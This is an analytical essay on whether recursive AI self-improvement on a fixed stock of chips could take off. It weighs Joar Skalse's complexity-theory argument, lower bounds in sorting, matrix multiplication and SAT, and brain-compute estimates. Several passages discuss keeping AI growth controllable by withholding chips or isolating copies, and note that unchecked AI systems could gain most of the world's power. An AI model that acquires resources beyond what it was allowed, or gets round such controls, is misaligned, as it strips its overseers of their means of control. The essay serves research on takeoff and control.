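# Recursive self-improvement with fixed resources: how to judge whether it can take off and whether its inputs can be controlled

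## The claim, and what "fixed resources" means

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves the algorithms that make AI, and the improved system does the next round of improving. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design machines better than itself. He expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

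Good's idea concerns a feedback loop in technology. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says the loop can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres together, and doesn't have to be one program rewriting its own code. Parts of it now exist. In its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute describes AI agents that write code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments at AI companies, while people still set the priorities. The institute reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a fully automated loop that needs no human intervention. The AI developer Anthropic uses the term in much the same way in *When AI builds itself*, published in mid-2026, and says "We are not there yet" about that stage.

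Both of those definitions specify who does the work but not what resources it uses, so a fully automated laboratory that doubled its stock of chips every year would satisfy them. Strong recursive self-improvement is narrower. It means large and sustained growth in capability that comes from better algorithms alone, with resources fixed. This matters because a better algorithm is much harder to see or take away than chips, which an outsider can count and withhold.

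### Skalse's argument

The AI safety researcher Joar Skalse argued that strong recursive self-improvement may be impossible. The argument appears in the comments on *How Smart Are Humans?*, a post in which Skalse doubts that people are vastly more intelligent than other animals. A commenter had replied that takeoff depends on how good AI becomes at AI research in particular. Skalse answered roughly as follows, where "general AI" means AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do.

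1. Extracting knowledge from data is a computational task, and so are planning and the other tasks of intelligence. Each has a minimum computational cost that no algorithm can beat.
2. An AI system that gets no further resources can grow more capable only by moving closer to that minimum.
3. Strong recursive self-improvement therefore requires the first general AI to start very far above the minimum at all the relevant tasks. The human brain must be very far above it too.
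4. Nobody knows whether either of these conditions holds.
5. If they fail, growth depends on memory, data and processor time, which people could control.

Skalse doesn't state the second step, but the third depends on it. Skalse states the third step in terms of Pareto-optimal algorithms, which are those that can't be improved in time, memory, data or quality of result without getting worse in another of these. We need a notion like this for intelligence because it covers many tasks. Yampolskiy (2015) observed in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that a change that helps general-purpose software in one area may hurt it in another, which makes it hard to claim that the new version is better.

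The phrase "all the relevant tasks" is slightly too strong. Suppose that a tenth of a system's computation goes to a task that already uses as little computation as possible. Even if every other task came to need no computation at all, the system would still need that tenth, so its total gain could never exceed tenfold (this is Amdahl's law). One task at its minimum therefore ends sustained growth eventually, but it may leave room for a large gain first, such as the tenfold gain here.

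The bigger problem is that step 3 depends mainly on the condition on the AI, not the one on the brain. Even if the brain sits exactly at the minimum, the first general AI might need 1,000 times as much computation to do the same work. That AI could then become 1,000 times more efficient on the chips it already has, which most people would count as strong recursive self-improvement. The brain's position would only determine where the process ends, at human efficiency rather than far beyond it. The condition on the brain therefore matters only if the first general AI is already about as efficient as a brain, or if the claim is about growth far past human efficiency.

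Skalse accepts that even if the brain's algorithm is roughly optimal, AI systems would "almost certainly" end up with far more cognitive power than people, because their operators can run them faster, give them more memory and data, copy them, and restore them to an earlier saved state. Skalse also says that in every plausible scenario, unchecked AI systems end up with most of the power on earth. Skalse disputes where their advantage would come from. If there is no strong recursive self-improvement, Skalse expects something closer to a sudden jump in economic growth than to a rapid climb to "Godlike intelligence", and thinks that people could steer the process by controlling the resources.

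Some commenters thought this made little difference. One wrote that a genius running at 10,000 times normal speed, in parallel over 10,000 times as many cores, already amounts to an AI god. But running 10,000 copies at 10,000 times normal speed takes about 100 million times the computing power of one copy at normal speed. On a fixed cluster, running more copies leaves less computing power to speed up each one. The objection therefore describes an AI with enormous resources, which is the case where Skalse thinks people have a way to control it.

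Another commenter objected that a group of AIs collectively far smarter than any human group would be as hard to contain as a single superhuman AI. Skalse agreed that this was true of a large group that interacts freely over a long period, but replied that people could keep the copies apart and still get useful work out of them. This seems right, though it assumes that people keep control of the chips.

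### Adding resources and improving algorithms

Almost any system performs better with more memory, a faster processor or more network bandwidth. Yampolskiy doesn't count these gains as recursive improvement because the system "doesn't become better at improving itself". New algorithms can improve that ability.

Yampolskiy draws the line slightly differently from Skalse. Yampolskiy's definition excludes a system that buys more memory of the kind it already has, but includes one that engineers a faster type of memory. Fixed resources rule out the faster memory too, as well as better chips that an AI designs, because both are new hardware that somebody has to manufacture.

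Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, and it doubles when that amount halves. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so 10,000 chips running algorithms twice as efficient have the same effective compute as 20,000 chips running the old ones. Forecasters like effective compute because capability tends to rise with it. But it can mislead people who are judging self-improvement, because it rises in the same way whether computing power or algorithmic efficiency grew.

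AI companies use computing power, or "compute", in several ways. Training compute produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on large amounts of data. Inference compute runs the finished model, whether for a customer or as an AI agent doing research. Experiment compute tests research ideas, often by training small models that are not meant for release. R&D compute is all the compute a developer uses to make better AI, which covers experiments, training and the AI agents that do research. It excludes the compute used to serve customers.

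Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), treat AI research as having two inputs, cognitive labour and research compute. AI systems that do research blur that division, because a company can now get more labour by using its chips to run more of these systems. That does not mean labour can replace experiments. An input is a bottleneck if a shortage of it limits output however much the other inputs grow. It is controllable if someone outside the AI system can measure it and withhold it. Experiment compute may be both, while a good research idea could easily be a bottleneck that nobody outside the system can withhold.

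A trick that halves the compute needed to run a finished model may not reduce the compute needed to train one. But according to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs as well.

### Whose resources are fixed?

"A fixed amount of resources" could describe at least three budgets, and a gain that counts as self-improvement under one can be the result of using more resources under another.

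The smallest budget is one program on one machine, so a program that copies itself to a second machine has acquired resources. Much of the early theory assumes this setup. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it through Eliezer Yudkowsky's "seed AI", a system whose improvements expand its capacity to improve, to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 description, in which the AI receives the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms".

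The next case is one laboratory with a fixed cluster of chips. The same copying adds no resources here if the laboratory already owned the second machine and it was idle. The whole research operation improves, including its people and testing tools. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop at this level and adjusts its measure of improvement for resources. Most of the current debate is about laboratories, as are the calculations that follow.

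The largest budget is the world's stock of chips, held fixed. A laboratory could still grow by renting, buying or stealing chips that others have. If the world held 10 million chips and one laboratory had 100,000 of them, that laboratory could grow a hundredfold before anyone made another chip or found a better algorithm. Freezing chip production would therefore leave a single developer plenty of room to expand, whereas freezing that developer's cluster would limit its growth but not its rivals'.

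Skalse's wording fits all three. The conclusion about control does not carry over so easily from one to another, because an operator controls the resources in the first case, a company or its regulator in the second, and some group of governments in the third.

### An example laboratory

Imagine a laboratory with 100,000 identical chips. It cannot get any more. The numbers are round and invented, and the laboratory divides its cluster like this:

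| Use | Chips | Part of R&D compute? |
|---|---:|---|
| Serving customers | 40,000 | No |
| Running experiments | 30,000 | Yes |
| Training the next model | 20,000 | Yes |
| Running AI researchers | 10,000 | Yes |

The laboratory has 60,000 chips for R&D. It uses 10,000 of them to run AI researchers, one per chip. Each AI researcher is an agent that works about as fast and as well as a human researcher. A training run uses 20,000 chips for 100 days, or 2 million chip-days.

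Suppose the AI researchers now find a way to run the same model with half the computation. Each of them needs only half a chip, so the laboratory can run 20,000 researchers on the same 10,000 chips without buying anything. In the simplest form of the feedback loop, these 20,000 researchers look for the next improvement, and if they find another doubling there will be 40,000.

There are still only 30,000 experiment chips, though, so doubling the number of AI researchers from 10,000 to 20,000 cuts the chips each has for testing ideas from three to one and a half. Whether the 20,000 make twice as much progress as the 10,000, or hardly any more, depends on how much thinking can replace testing.

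An easier way to get 20,000 AI researchers is to take 10,000 chips away from customers. This doubles the headcount as before, but the algorithms stay the same. Counting this as self-improvement is a common mistake because the two cases look alike from outside the company. In both, the company owns the same chips and its research workforce has doubled. The difference is that R&D compute has risen from 60,000 chips to 70,000. This method also has a limit. Once the laboratory has moved all 40,000 customer chips, it has 50,000 AI researchers, five times what it started with, but no chips left to serve customers or add more researchers.

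In practice, growth will come from both added chips and better algorithms. Suppose the laboratory reports four times as many AI researchers as a year ago, running on twice as many chips. The algorithms then account for a factor of two (4 ÷ 2). Their contribution is always the growth in output divided by the growth in chips devoted to it. The same division applies when the laboratory moves chips from experiments to AI researchers, even though total R&D compute stays the same.

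It is less clear how to count chips that better algorithms free from serving customers. If the model needs half as much compute to run, the laboratory can serve the same customers just as well with 20,000 chips, and it may move the other 20,000 to research. This is a real gain from fixed resources if the whole cluster is the fixed resource, but an outside addition if R&D compute is. It seems cleaner to hold R&D compute fixed and treat the freed chips as a separate bonus. The bonus is small anyway, because however efficient the model becomes, this can free at most the 40,000 chips that serve customers, a one-time increase of two thirds in R&D compute.

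A fixed cluster supplies a fixed amount of computation per day, so the total depends on how long it runs. If the laboratory trains its model for 200 days instead of 100, it uses 4 million chip-days and will probably get a better model, with no new chips and no better algorithm. Skalse overlooks this in Step 2 of the argument, which holds only if the comparison fixes both the number of chips and the length of the training run.

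### How far, and how fast

Skalse's argument conflates how large the total gain can be with whether the gains speed up. The total gain depends on the room for improvement, meaning how many times more efficient the best possible algorithm is than the current one. If that factor is eight, the laboratory can double its efficiency three times and finish with 80,000 AI researchers on the original 10,000 chips. A factor of 1,024 allows ten doublings and more than 10 million researchers.

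The speed of progress depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives two simple examples, in which doubling the effort either doubles efficiency (r = 1) or quadruples it (r = 2). In the simplest model, where only the number of AI researchers matters, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the growth rate rises as algorithms improve, without growth in any outside input.

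One laboratory can have more room to improve efficiency than another but a lower r. Suppose the first has room for a factor of 1,024 and an r of one half, the second has room for a factor of only eight and an r of 2, and each takes a year to double its efficiency the first time. In the simplest model, each doubling at the first laboratory takes twice as long as the one before. Its first three doublings take one, two and four years, so efficiency rises eightfold in seven years, and reaching the limit takes 1,023 years. At the second laboratory, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so it reaches its eightfold limit in a little over two years and can't improve further.

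Strong recursive self-improvement therefore requires a system to start far from the best possible algorithm, but that distance is not sufficient. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is set to work on its own source code. It might become 20% faster on the first pass and 3% faster on the second, then find nothing more after a few more passes, for a total gain of about 24%. It has used up the improvements that its own method can find, but a programmer with a different idea might still make it many times faster.

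The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" as different claims. The computer scientist Toby Walsh argued in 2016 that an AI might improve itself infinitely many times and still gain only a bounded amount. Yampolskiy (2017) replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* that diminishing returns can add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + .... That is true, but growth without limit can still be very slow. This series needs more than 12,000 terms to pass 10. It also can't describe efficiency at a fixed set of tasks if each task requires some minimum amount of resources, because efficiency then has a ceiling.

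Separating the two also changes the conclusion about control. Skalse concludes that growth would be controllable by assuming that the first general AI is already close to optimal. But the laboratory with the low r is far from optimal, and after a few years its quickest way to a much better model would be to get more chips, which somebody could refuse to sell it. Growth can therefore depend on controllable inputs even if today's algorithms are very wasteful. The laboratory with the high r has much less room to improve, but it would use all of it in just over two years without needing more chips, so withholding them would not prevent that growth.

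## Finding where mathematics sets a limit

Skalse's argument starts from the claim that every task of intelligence requires some minimum amount of computation. For a few tasks, mathematicians have proved a lower bound, which is an amount of computation that no algorithm of the kind the proof considers can go below. The bound covers algorithms of that kind that nobody has thought of yet, so it still applies to an AI that has improved itself many times.

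A lower bound is the proven minimum number of steps for a task, so the task must be defined exactly, including what counts as a step and whether an approximate answer will do. Dividing the number of steps the current algorithm takes by this minimum gives an upper limit on the speedup from a better algorithm, though the best achievable speedup may be much smaller. Both step counts usually depend on the size of the input, n, and apply to the worst case, the hardest input of that size.

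### Sorting

A program that sorts by comparison gets information about the order of its n items only by comparing two of them at a time. The items can start in n! orders (n × (n − 1) × ... × 1). Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. In the worst case the program therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons, which grows like n log₂ n.

For a million items, the minimum is about 18.49 million comparisons. Merge sort, a standard method that splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way and then merges them, never needs more than about 18.95 million, so no future algorithm can cut that maximum by more than about 2.4%. A crude program that compares every item with every other makes about 500 billion comparisons. That is about 27,000 times the minimum, and switching to merge sort removes nearly all of the excess.

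A limit on one way of doing a task is easy to mistake for a limit on the task itself. The minimum of 18 million steps for sorting a million records applies only to sorting by comparison. A clerk sorting the records by year of birth can put each record in a pile for its year, using about 120 piles. That takes about a million steps and no comparisons between records.

### Matrix multiplication

Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method students learn takes n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. The answer has n² entries, so no method can take fewer than about n² steps. For decades nobody knew where between n² and n³ the minimum lay. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), Volker Strassen reached about n^2.81 in 1969, others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371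 by 2024, and many researchers expected it to eventually reach 2.

*Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Gasarch, 2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that Google DeepMind lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication to 2.37117 in August 2026, OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October, and OpenAI proved in November that 2.25 is the best possible. The table applies these exponents to matrices with 10,000 rows and columns. It ignores constant factors, so it compares rates of growth and doesn't predict running times.

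| Method or limit | Growth | Steps for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---:|
| School method | n³ | 1 trillion |
| Strassen, 1969 | n^2.81 | about 170 billion |
| Record in August 2026 | n^2.371 | about 3 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | n^2.25 | 1 billion |
| Size of the answer | n² | 100 million |

The gap between the best known algorithm and the best proven lower bound gives only an upper limit on the room for improvement, because either a better algorithm or a stronger lower bound can close it. In August 2026, the gap for matrix multiplication was a factor of thirty, from 3 billion steps to 100 million. In October, OpenAI found an algorithm that needed a third as many steps. In November, a proof showed that the remaining tenfold improvement was impossible.

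The November proof also rules out more approaches than an earlier result that looks similar. Maier reports that Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam had shown that OpenAI's kind of argument could never get below 2.25, which left open whether another approach could. OpenAI then ruled out every approach that uses only arithmetic operations. It assumed that a faster algorithm exists and used it to repeatedly compress a type of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The compression eventually makes the network smaller than a separate theorem allows, so no such algorithm can exist.

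The result also shows that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least half of n^2.25 multiplications or divisions, for every n and however many additions are used. For n = 10,000, that is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the school method. A system that uses the school method on matrices of this size can cut its multiplications by a factor of 2,000 at most. In practice it will gain far less, because the exponent describes what happens as n grows without limit, and Maier expects no change to practical computing.

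The theorem limits how far the computation for one matrix multiplication can be reduced, not how many multiplications an AI needs, so it doesn't cap self-improvement at 2,000. A developer who gets the same capability from a model a tenth the size avoids most of the multiplications. The theorem also applies to exact products, whereas AI chips round heavily. Gasarch points out that nobody has proved a matching bound for Boolean circuits, which work on individual bits, as real chips do.

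### Satisfiability and P versus NP

Skalse's example is satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem consists of true/false variables and a list of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false or C is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. When each condition mentions three variables, the problem is called 3-SAT. The obvious method is to try every combination of values, but 100 variables have about 10³⁰ combinations.

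A computer can check a proposed answer to a SAT problem in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Problems whose solutions can be checked this quickly form the class NP. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If SAT is in P, then so is every problem in NP.

As of 3 December 2026, nobody had proved whether P equals NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that day, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), that he believes they differ and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, put his confidence that they differ at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

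In *How Smart Are Humans?*, Skalse writes that however much people optimise a SAT solver, it will take exponential time in the worst case unless P = NP. This is slightly wrong. If P ≠ NP, SAT takes more than polynomial time in the worst case, but some running times fall between polynomial and exponential. For example, an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps on n variables would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 10,000 variables, while exhaustive search would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

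The claim that 3-SAT takes exponential time is a separate conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and it is false. Under the hypothesis, the running time of every 3-SAT algorithm grows at least as fast as 2 to the power cn, for some fixed c above zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) explains that OpenAI announced an algorithm in October 2026 whose exponent is of the order of n × log log n / √(log n), which grows more slowly than n. The algorithm works for any fixed number of variables per condition. Anthropic followed with its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both algorithms can also count the solutions.

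None of this makes SAT easier in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own settings that the new algorithm just tries every combination until a formula reaches 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (a clause is one of the conditions), a number with more than 39,000 digits. The algorithm is therefore an exhaustive search on any formula that fits in a computer's memory. Fortnow notes that it also gives nothing new for another hard problem, the travelling salesman problem, where the best algorithms still take about 2ⁿ steps for n cities.

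Other conjectured limits were disproved in the same month, and Aaronson describes two in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026). Researchers had believed that 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, required essentially n² steps for a list of n numbers. Virginia Williams and Josh Alman, using a key idea from an Anthropic model, lowered the exponent to 1.9992. On a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2%, even if the new algorithm has no extra overhead. They also lowered the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995.

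Anyone who uses a lower bound should check whether it is a theorem or depends on a conjecture. The sorting bound is a theorem. In September 2026 a careful writer could still have cited the Exponential Time Hypothesis as the reason that SAT would always take exponential time, but by November it had been disproved. The algorithms that disproved these conjectures made almost no difference at input sizes anyone can use, so a false conjecture can still be a good guide to how much computation a problem takes in practice.

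### What VP ≠ VNP rules out

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved, without relying on any conjecture, a limit concerning the permanent of a matrix. The permanent is a sum with one term for each way to choose one entry from every row so that no two are in the same column. Each term is the product of the chosen entries. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. If the entries record which workers can do which jobs, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the permanent is the number of ways to give each worker a different job that they can do.

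The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products have a minus sign (ad − bc). Computers can calculate it in polynomial time. In the 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no similar shortcut exists for the permanent, which is written VP ≠ VNP. VP contains the families of polynomials that a computer can calculate with polynomially many additions and multiplications. VNP contains all of VP, as well as the permanent.

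Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) states Anthropic's theorem exactly. Any calculation of the permanent of an n × n matrix that uses only additions and multiplications, and may reuse intermediate results, needs a number of operations that grows at least as fast as 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3), for some constant c. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. Aaronson adds that OpenAI's version has 5/4 in place of 4/3. The theorem holds for ordinary numbers and for every other number system of this kind except those in which 1 + 1 = 0, where the permanent and the determinant are the same.

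Self-improvement cannot overcome this limit, but the limit is low. If c were 1 and the logarithm base 2, the limit would not exceed n³ operations until the matrix had more than 134 million rows. For 1,000 rows it would be about 3 million operations, whereas the best known method takes around 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits. The theorem therefore allows for an enormous improvement in calculating permanents, although nobody knows whether one exists.

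The theorem doesn't settle P versus NP either. Fortnow explains that it doesn't even imply the closest equivalent result for ordinary circuits, which may be much more powerful than circuits limited to addition and multiplication. It also applies only to computing the permanent exactly. When no entry is negative, fast randomised methods can already estimate the permanent to any desired accuracy, so the limit wouldn't apply to an AI that needed only a rough count of the ways to assign the workers.

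### From hard problems to limited minds

Hard problems do limit how much an AI gains from greater efficiency. Suppose an AI can find the next improvement to its design only by trying every combination of a set of yes/no choices. If it becomes 1,000 times more efficient, it can search designs with only ten more choices than before, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Each further thousandfold gain adds another ten. If AI research were like this, self-improvement would stall very quickly.

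AI research probably isn't like this, because researchers don't search blindly. SAT solvers don't either, and they have improved enormously even though their worst case is still terrible. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared how many of the same test problems were solved by solvers from about 20 years earlier on a modern computer and by modern solvers on a computer about 20 years old. It concluded that two decades of better algorithms had helped at least as much as two decades of better hardware.

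Modern solvers improved by exploiting structure in practical problems. In conflict-driven clause learning, a solver that reaches a contradiction identifies which earlier choices caused it, then adds a condition that rules out that combination. This can eliminate a vast number of possibilities at once. The method may still take exponential time on a formula built to defeat it. Fortnow's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that OpenAI's new algorithm will never beat this older method in practice, even though the new algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee.

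The Time Leap experiment is good evidence that a daunting worst case can leave plenty of room for improvement, but weaker evidence for strong recursive self-improvement. People wrote the solvers, and they could test ideas on better computers every year, so their resources were not fixed. The result also depends on the choice of test problems, and a different set might have favoured the hardware.

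In *Complexity no Bar to AI* (2014), the independent writer Gwern Branwen gives several replies to the complexity argument, including that worst cases may be rare, as with SAT. Fortnow similarly argues that even if P and NP differ, solvers and neural networks may still handle the problems people care about well. Codebreaking is one exception. It is hard because cryptographers choose problems that have no helpful structure, so an AI trying to break a good code could not count on meeting an easy case.

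Another reply is that approximate answers may be good enough. A delivery company loses little if its route is 1% longer than the shortest one. This reply works for many problems but not all, and we now know more about where it fails. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns large systems of simple equations. Even when some assignment of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is as hard as any problem in NP. Aaronson explains that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is therefore just as hard. These results still concern only the worst case, so the first reply applies to them too.

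Constant factors make a bigger difference to Skalse's argument. Complexity theorists usually ignore them, so they treat an algorithm that takes 1,000 × n log n steps as equivalent to one that takes n log n. A laboratory that switched from the slower algorithm to the faster one would become 1,000 times more efficient, but the growth rate in a theorem would stay the same. The example laboratory, which runs 10,000 AI researchers on 10,000 chips, could then run 10 million researchers on the same chips.

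Skalse's wording leaves even more room than that, since it puts the brain within what may be "some small-ish polynomial factor" of optimal for most relevant tasks. A polynomial factor grows with the size of the problem. If the factor is only √n, the brain uses 1,000 times as much computation as necessary on a task with a million pieces of input. A theorist could fairly call that close to optimal, but it would allow a thousandfold gain on fixed hardware, which Skalse's argument is supposed to rule out. The argument works only if the first general AI is within a small constant factor of the minimum, and complexity theory gives no reason to expect that.

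Finally, Branwen replies that a small advantage can be decisive. An AI with a 51% chance of winning each of 10,000 independent contests will win the majority of them about 98% of the time. So a ceiling just above human ability might not protect anyone in markets or war. This is a good reason to worry about AI even if Skalse is right, but it doesn't refute Skalse, who already accepts that unchecked AI systems would end up with most of the power.

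### Finding the simplest explanation

Skalse's second argument from complexity concerns learning. It came up when a commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* called human performance at AI research "abysmal". The commenter's example was the rectified linear unit, a very simple component of neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. A paper in *Nature* explained its advantages in 2000, the field ignored it for about a decade, and by 2015 it was dominant.

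Skalse asks what human learning is abysmal compared to. People certainly learn less from their data than it would in principle allow. But drawing every possible conclusion might take an impossible amount of computation, so the comparison should be with what a feasible algorithm could learn. One ideal method of learning is to find the simplest explanation that fits all the data. No algorithm can do this in every case if an explanation can be any computer program, and Skalse says the problem is still at least exponentially hard if it has to be a Boolean circuit. Every mind must therefore model most of its data crudely and use rules of thumb to decide what to examine more closely. Skalse expects that even an AI at the limit of its abilities would often miss things that seem obvious in hindsight.

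The claim about programs is a theorem, but the claim about circuits is too strong, at least when the data lists the correct output for every possible input. A computer can then check quickly whether a proposed circuit fits, so the problem is in NP, and nobody has proved that it is hard. Exhaustive search is infeasible. There are about 10³⁰ programs just 100 bits long, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years.

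I think Skalse is right that a perfect learner is impossible and that every real one will overlook things. But the brain can't find the simplest explanation either, so it uses shortcuts, as an AI would. We can't work out how much better one set of shortcuts can be than another just from knowing that perfection is impossible. An AI that read the neglected papers of 2000 and tested their ideas could have adopted the rectified linear unit years earlier than researchers did, without having to find the simplest explanation.

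To calculate how far a learning system is from its ceiling, we would need a lower bound on a task such as "learn enough from these books to do AI research". Nobody can define that task precisely enough to prove anything about it. Even for precisely defined tasks, we mostly can't prove such limits on neural networks. Fortnow's example is finding a large group of people on a social network who are all friends with one another. To prove P ≠ NP, a mathematician would have to show that no setting of a neural network's internal numbers, and no other algorithm, solves this problem efficiently. Researchers don't yet understand why neural networks work as well as they do, so for now the only way to judge how much they can still improve is to measure them.

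## Estimating how much room today's algorithms leave

One rough way to estimate how much a learning system could still improve is to compare AI with the human brain, and another is to look at how much efficiency researchers have gained so far.

The brain learns with limited resources, so comparing it with an AI can give a minimum for how much the AI's algorithm could improve, whereas the sorting bound gives a maximum. If the brain reaches some level of ability with a thousandth of the computation the AI needs, the AI's algorithm has room for at least a thousandfold improvement, provided that chips can run something like the brain's method.

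### Words and tokens

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that makes about 210 million words over 18 years. Patel puts the training text of the leading language models at between tens and hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model trained on 50 trillion tokens has had about 240,000 times as much text as the person.

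A bigger model needs less data to reach the same quality, but size alone can't close this gap. Researchers describe the relationship with a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are constants. Infinitely many parameters would remove the middle term but not the last one. Patel calculates that this would cut the data needed for a given loss only about tenfold, so people probably learn in a way that scaling up current models wouldn't reproduce.

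Patel objects to the idea that evolution did most of the brain's training, because the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Children also learn from what they see and hear, which might add tens of billions of tokens or more, but blind and deaf people miss much of this and are just as intelligent as everyone else.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts more weight on what people already know when they start a task. It describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues gave people a simple video game and then disguised the objects, ladders and other visual cues. Players who had finished the original in under two minutes took more than twenty. Most of the changes barely affected a learning program that played a related game, because it had never used those cues.

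Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who studies brain-like learning, replied in the comments that a gap remains even if the AI gets the same life experience as a person. No existing program could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, Byrnes argues, somebody would have built self-driving cars that way.

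The post's most important claim for a laboratory with fixed chips is that most ways of learning from less data use more computation. Examples include using larger models and having the AI practice inside a simulation it has learned. Algorithmic efficiency counts only computation, so a method that needs a tenth of the data but twice the computation is less efficient. The 240,000-fold gap in text is therefore very weak evidence of how much room for improvement remains. Byrnes expects human-level AI to need just one gaming graphics card, even for training, but bases that guess mainly on how much the brain computes.

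### The computation in a childhood

Nobody has measured how much the brain computes. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* compared several ways to estimate it, and most gave between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain. Eighteen years is about 570 million seconds, so a brain running at that rate would perform about 5.7 × 10²³ operations by age 18.

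Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. Suppose such a model uses a tenth of them for each token, as many current designs do, and trains on 50 trillion tokens. Its training would then take 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³), or 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Brain's operations per second | Operations in 18 years | Training run ÷ childhood |
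|---|---:|---:|
| 10¹³ | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 26,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 5.7 × 10²³ | 260 |
| 10¹⁷ | 5.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 |

With the middle estimate, training has room for at least a 260-fold improvement, but that minimum could be anywhere from 3-fold to 26,000-fold. The comparison with a person is also uneven, because the model learns law, medicine and dozens of languages, which no single person does. A system that only had to do AI research might not need most of that knowledge.

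A recent data-centre chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, the same as the middle estimate for the brain. If the example laboratory uses chips like this, each of its AI researchers already runs on about as much computation as a human researcher. The comparison with the brain would then show that training can take much less computation, but not that the laboratory can run more AI researchers on its 10,000 chips.

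### Is the brain close to the limit?

We can't use the brain comparison to estimate how much further an AI could go after matching the brain. People often address this question by comparing humans with other animals. Humans build computers and chimpanzees don't, so a modest change in the brain seems to have produced an enormous gain, and another change might do the same.

Skalse doubts this in *How Smart Are Humans?* and suggests that language may explain most of the gap between chimpanzees and people. People might be only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates, but language lets them exchange complex ideas and build on what earlier generations knew. If so, the gap is no evidence that a similar gain beyond human intelligence is possible, because a species can acquire language only once.

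A commenter replied that AIs can share knowledge far better than people can by talking. A teacher needs years to pass on part of a skill, but an operator can copy a whole trained AI without loss, and it may even be possible to merge two AIs. The commenter also thought that humans probably have a primitive version of whatever gave them their advantage, because they took over the world as soon as they were able to. Skalse agreed that AI would have these advantages.

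A human institution has to raise and educate every researcher separately, while the laboratory trains one model and runs 10,000 copies. The training run therefore works out to 1.5 × 10²² operations per researcher, about a fortieth of the middle estimate for a childhood. This advantage doesn't add to the room for improvement, because the laboratory already has it.

Neuroscience gives Skalse some support. Suzana Herculano-Houzel measured how many cells brains contain by dissolving the tissue and counting the nuclei. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as expected for a primate brain of its size, and in a 2009 paper Herculano-Houzel called it a "linearly scaled-up primate brain". If people are cleverer than chimpanzees partly because they have about three times as many neurons, then some of the gap comes from extra resources rather than a better algorithm.

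But this doesn't show that the primate design is near optimal. Evolution may have enlarged a mediocre design because enlarging it was easier than replacing it. A cell count would also miss small changes in wiring or learning that made a large difference. And as another commenter told Skalse, mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have adapted the brain to them.

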